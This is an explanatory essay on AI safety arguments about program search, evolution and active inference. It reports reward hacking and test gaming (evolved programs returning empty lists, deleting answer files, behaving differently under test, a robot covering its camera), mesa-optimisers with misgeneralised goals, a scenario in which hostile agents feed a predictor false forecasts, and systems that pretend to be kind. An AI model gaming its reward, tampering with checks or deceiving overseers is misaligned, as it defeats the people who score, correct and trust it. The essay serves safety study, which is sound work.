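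In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movement but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some adding a somersault to keep moving. To prevent this, he had to let each creature settle before scoring began.

GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty programs by evolving them, scores each candidate by how many tests it passes. One test for a sorting program checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another program-repair experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the right answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score. Some evolved programs also behaved differently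 under test than in normal operation.

In each case the researchers could inspect the winning solution, correct the scoring function and start again. This helps much less if the first exploit does serious damage.

### Learned optimisers

A search can also produce a system with a goal of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimiser as a system that searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective represented inside it. If training produces such a system, they call it a mesa-optimiser. Its objective is one that led to good performance in training, and it may differ from the objective its developers used to train it.

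In their example, an agent is rewarded for reaching the door in a maze, and every door in training is red, so the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent with the second goal would competently navigate to the furniture instead of the door.

Evolution and program search can't separate the two goals by score either, so the choice depends on the method's inductive bias. A preference for short programs could make things worse. If a test for redness takes 5 bits in the system's language and a test for doors takes 20, the prior favours the red-seeking program by 2¹⁵, or about 33,000 to 1. However, someone who read the program might notice that it tests for redness and not doors.

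The programs that DreamCoder and AlexNot find are too small and narrow for this to be a serious danger. The danger becomes more plausible when the search covers large networks or long programs, because some of those can plan.

### The argument from human evolution

People often cite human evolution as evidence that this has already happened once. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, and it produced brains that plan but mostly pursue other things; some people even decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues use this example, but call it only an evocative analogy and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

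A stronger version of the argument is that an AI system's abilities might jump during training, and that whatever had kept it safe might then stop working. This hypothetical jump is called the sharp left turn. Human abilities made a similar jump, growing enormously in a period too short for evolution to change the brain much.

Pope (2023) replies in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. For most of history, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Once culture could preserve even one ten-thousandth of it, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change. Pope argues that to recreate this, a developer would have to build an inner learner with no reference to human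 values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised.

He also denies that modern humans are like a trained model in a new environment. He argues that each person learns from scratch, so people today are like a new training run on different data.

Pope's reply answers the claim about speed well, at least for present training methods. It also applies to evolution strategies, which score a network's behaviour directly and carry the improved weights forward. It is less reassuring about using evolution to design learning algorithms, where each candidate learns from scratch, gets a score and is then discarded. Like human evolution, that process combines selection across candidates with learning within each one, though the imbalance between the two needn't be as extreme. Even if Pope is right about the cause, humans are still an example of selection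 producing planners whose goals differ from the selection criterion.

### The malign prior argument

Bayesian learning over programs has a stranger potential problem. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal predictor that considers every program a general-purpose computer could run. It uses the prior that halves with every extra bit of program length, and averages the forecasts of all the programs that reproduce the data so far. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that hostile agents could control some of these forecasts. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, developed the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

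1. The laws of a vast universe can be short to write down, so some short programs simulate whole universes.
2. Intelligent life evolves in some of them and eventually controls a great deal of its surroundings.
3. These agents work out that predictors elsewhere use this prior, and that some of those predictors guide important decisions.
4. A program that simulates a universe must also specify where in that universe to read its output. The agents guess which places are easiest to specify and write data there.
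5. They copy a predictor's past data accurately, so that their program keeps its weight. When an important decision comes, they write a false forecast that serves their own interests.

The competing honest program simulates our universe and reads the output of the predictor's camera. Nobody knows the real program lengths, but as an invented example, suppose the laws take 400 bits in both programs and locating the camera takes another 300, so the honest program's total is 700. The agents' output location might take only 50 bits. But they have to divide their effort among many possible predictors, and if one in 2²⁰⁰ of their outputs copies this one, that adds the equivalent of 200 bits. Their total is then 650, so their program gets 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times the weight of the honest one. If only one in 2³⁰⁰ of their outputs copied this predictor, the honest program would win by the same factor.

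The most practical objection is that nobody can build this predictor. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes the familiar problems that the prior is not computable and that it depends on the choice of universal computer. A real program search has to run its candidate programs, and a candidate that simulates a universe would never finish in time. A far more capable system might reason about such universes without simulating them, but no existing system is close to doing this.

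The agents can also deceive the predictor only a limited number of times, because a program loses nearly all its weight when it makes a confident false forecast. In theory, the total error is at most proportional to the length of the true program. This limit offers little protection if one bad decision could be catastrophic.

The argument is still debated. In the title of a 2022 post listed in LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, Charlie Steiner accepts that the prior is malign but adds, "It's not a big deal." In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) gives the argument some credence because Solomonoff's predictor doesn't account for the fact that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts, which an attacker may be able to exploit. He still has many reservations. The argument is best treated as a warning about idealised designs, because none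 of the systems in the eight cases could support such an attack.

### Planners that maximise a stated reward

Reward tampering is a more immediate concern in systems built to plan for reward, which Turner's argument doesn't cover.

Suppose a cleaning robot gets a point for every hour its camera shows no rubbish. It predicts that ten hours of tidying will earn six points, because people keep dropping things, and that covering the camera for the same ten hours will earn ten. A planner that maximises points will cover the camera. The program that deleted the answer files arose through random changes, but a planner can work out such tricks in advance, and a better world model makes them easier to find.

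Designers can reduce the problem by rewarding the predicted state of the room instead of the camera's reading. But an agent that learns its reward function from experience, as WorldCoder does, may learn the wrong one, because "no rubbish in the room" and "no rubbish in the picture" fit the same data until something blocks the camera. WorldCoder's reward function is ordinary code, so a person could at least find this mistake and correct it. AXIOM's games don't test for tampering, because nothing the player does can change how the game keeps score.

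### How large can a readable program be?

The strongest safety claim for learned programs is that people can read them. People can easily read a ten-line rule for an ARC puzzle, but DreamCoder's libraries are harder to read.

Chollet's interviewers asked whether AGI could fit in 10,000 lines of code. Somebody reading 200 lines an hour could finish that much code in 50 hours and still not know what the program will do. The leaked Claude Code file has 486 branch points, and if each were an independent yes-or-no choice, there would be about 10¹⁴⁶ paths through it. Lehman and colleagues point out that for many programs, the only way to find out the result is to run them.

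A short program may also depend on a large store of learned facts. Monty's maps store roughly 52,000 numbers per household object. A person can understand any one point on a map, but nobody could check them all. An AI system with broad knowledge would need to store far more.

How readable a program is depends on its organisation as well as its size. A skilled team can understand a well-organised program of several thousand lines but may not understand a tangled one of a hundred. A search that rewards only brevity and accuracy does not favour well-organised programs. Learned programs are still easier to test and edit than a billion weights, even when no one understands the whole program.

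### Could explicit models support proofs?

A mathematical proof might establish that a system is safe even if the system is too complicated to understand by reading it. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that proof was the only path to controllable AGI, and that AI could help by turning what networks have learned into code that people can verify. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues described "guaranteed safe AI" as combining a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets it.

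A water tank shows how such a proof works. Suppose a controller halves any error in the water level each minute, disturbances add at most 1 cm a minute, and the tank overflows if the level is more than 4 cm too high. If the error is at most 2 cm now, then a minute later it is at most

½ × 2 + 1 = 2 cm

One line of arithmetic therefore proves that the error will never exceed 2 cm. But if a storm adds 3 cm a minute, the error can rise from 2 to 4 and then to 5 cm. The tank then overflows even though the proof contains no mistake.

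Andrew Dickson raised the critics' main objection in 2024, arguing that proofs apply to models and that nobody has a model of people, biology or society accurate enough to prove much about an AI system's effects on them. Writing the specification is just as hard, because someone would have to translate "causes no serious harm" into a precise statement about the model's variables.

Dalrymple argues in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI systems find it harder to game feedback from proofs, because a proof has to cover all cases, not just the tested ones. Proofs do avoid this weakness of tests, but they don't correct a faulty specification. If GenProg's specification had been "the output is in order", the program that returned an empty list could have been proved correct. The specification also needed to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

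Proofs work best for software, where the model can closely match the actual system. A well-known success is seL4, an operating system core of about 9,000 lines of code. Proving it correct took around 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. She also acknowledges that the effort required for proofs has scaled badly with system size.

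### What happened to Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI is the largest test of this approach described here. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs it with £59 million. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could control systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were to work on quantitative guarantees for applications.

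In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI systems. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, who succeeded him, says £18 million was moved from that work into mathematical tools. She also says international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

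The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight projects, sharing £22 million, that test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware are secure. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of work on physical applications such as energy and supply chains, although existing first-round projects could finish. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

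These changes don't refute the idea of guaranteed safe AI, but they leave its most ambitious claims untested. They also weaken the case for replacing gradient descent to get proofs. In ARIA's plan, trained AI agents write the models and search for proofs, and a small trusted program checks the results. The systems under test can also include neural networks.

### Claims for active inference

Supporters of active inference say that it makes an agent's preferences explicit and lets people inspect the agent's beliefs. In 2023, Mahault Albarracin and colleagues proposed agents that also model their own reasoning so that they can explain their decisions. They presented a design and an argument for it, but did not test it on a capable system.

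AXIOM gives some support to the claim about transparency, because people can identify its objects, its simple motions and the events it associates with reward. But the evidence comes from ten games with a few coloured shapes, and an active inference agent built from neural networks would lose most of this advantage.

An agent's behavior can also be hard to predict from its explicit preferences. In the restaurant example, raising the preference for a good meal from 0.8 to 0.99 stopped the agent from ever trying the new restaurant. Another problem is that active inference usually defines preferences over observations. An agent that prefers to observe a clean room could satisfy that preference by changing what its camera detects, just as the cleaning robot could. Designers can define preferences over states of the world instead, but the agent then relies on its own beliefs about those states,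 which may be wrong.

### A sudden arrival?

The most alarming argument about a successor to today's methods is that it might appear very quickly. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes returns to a scenario common in earlier discussions of AI risk, in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months. He thinks something like this could happen if researchers discover how the brain learns. He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take at most about 30 person-years of research.

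The human brain suggests that large amounts of computation may be unnecessary. Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match it. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so matching a brain's first thirty years would take about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. This estimate leaves out what evolution built into the brain before birth, which researchers would have to find some other way.

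In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that such a system would be dangerous by default. Without human writing to imitate, it would choose actions because it expected them to lead to reward, and the reward function would be computer code, applied as written even where that differed from what its programmers meant. He expects to see more failures like that of a game-playing program that paused *Tetris* forever to avoid losing. Unless someone invents new safety techniques, he thinks, a system of this kind that seemed kind would almost certainly be pretending.

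Byrnes describes brain-like AI as a form of machine learning, closer to MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns a model of a game and plans with it, than to a language model. He isn't predicting the end of gradient descent, and he says he doesn't mean evolutionary search. He is concerned about losing imitation learning, which could also happen in a system trained by gradients.

One reply is that inventions usually improve gradually. Christiano argued in 2018 that before anyone builds an AI system that transforms the world, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already very useful, which would give people some warning. Pope doubts that AI research has an untapped source of computation like the one that culture let humans use. He thinks AI progress could speed up through systems that do AI research or gather their own training data, but he expects that researchers can study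 both abilities in weaker systems first.

The eight cases modestly support these replies. Numenta and Vicarious both looked to the brain for a shortcut and made limited, gradual progress, and the local learning rules improved over years of published work. But a few unsuccessful attempts can't show that nobody will find the right method, and early versions of that method might look no more impressive than these attempts did.

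Current safety work might not apply to such a method, even if the method arrived slowly. Ammann lists this among the open questions for ARIA's programme, which relies on AI agents being reasonably trustworthy. Byrnes is researching a reward function that would make a brain-like system value kindness for its own sake, as most people do, and he considers that problem unsolved.
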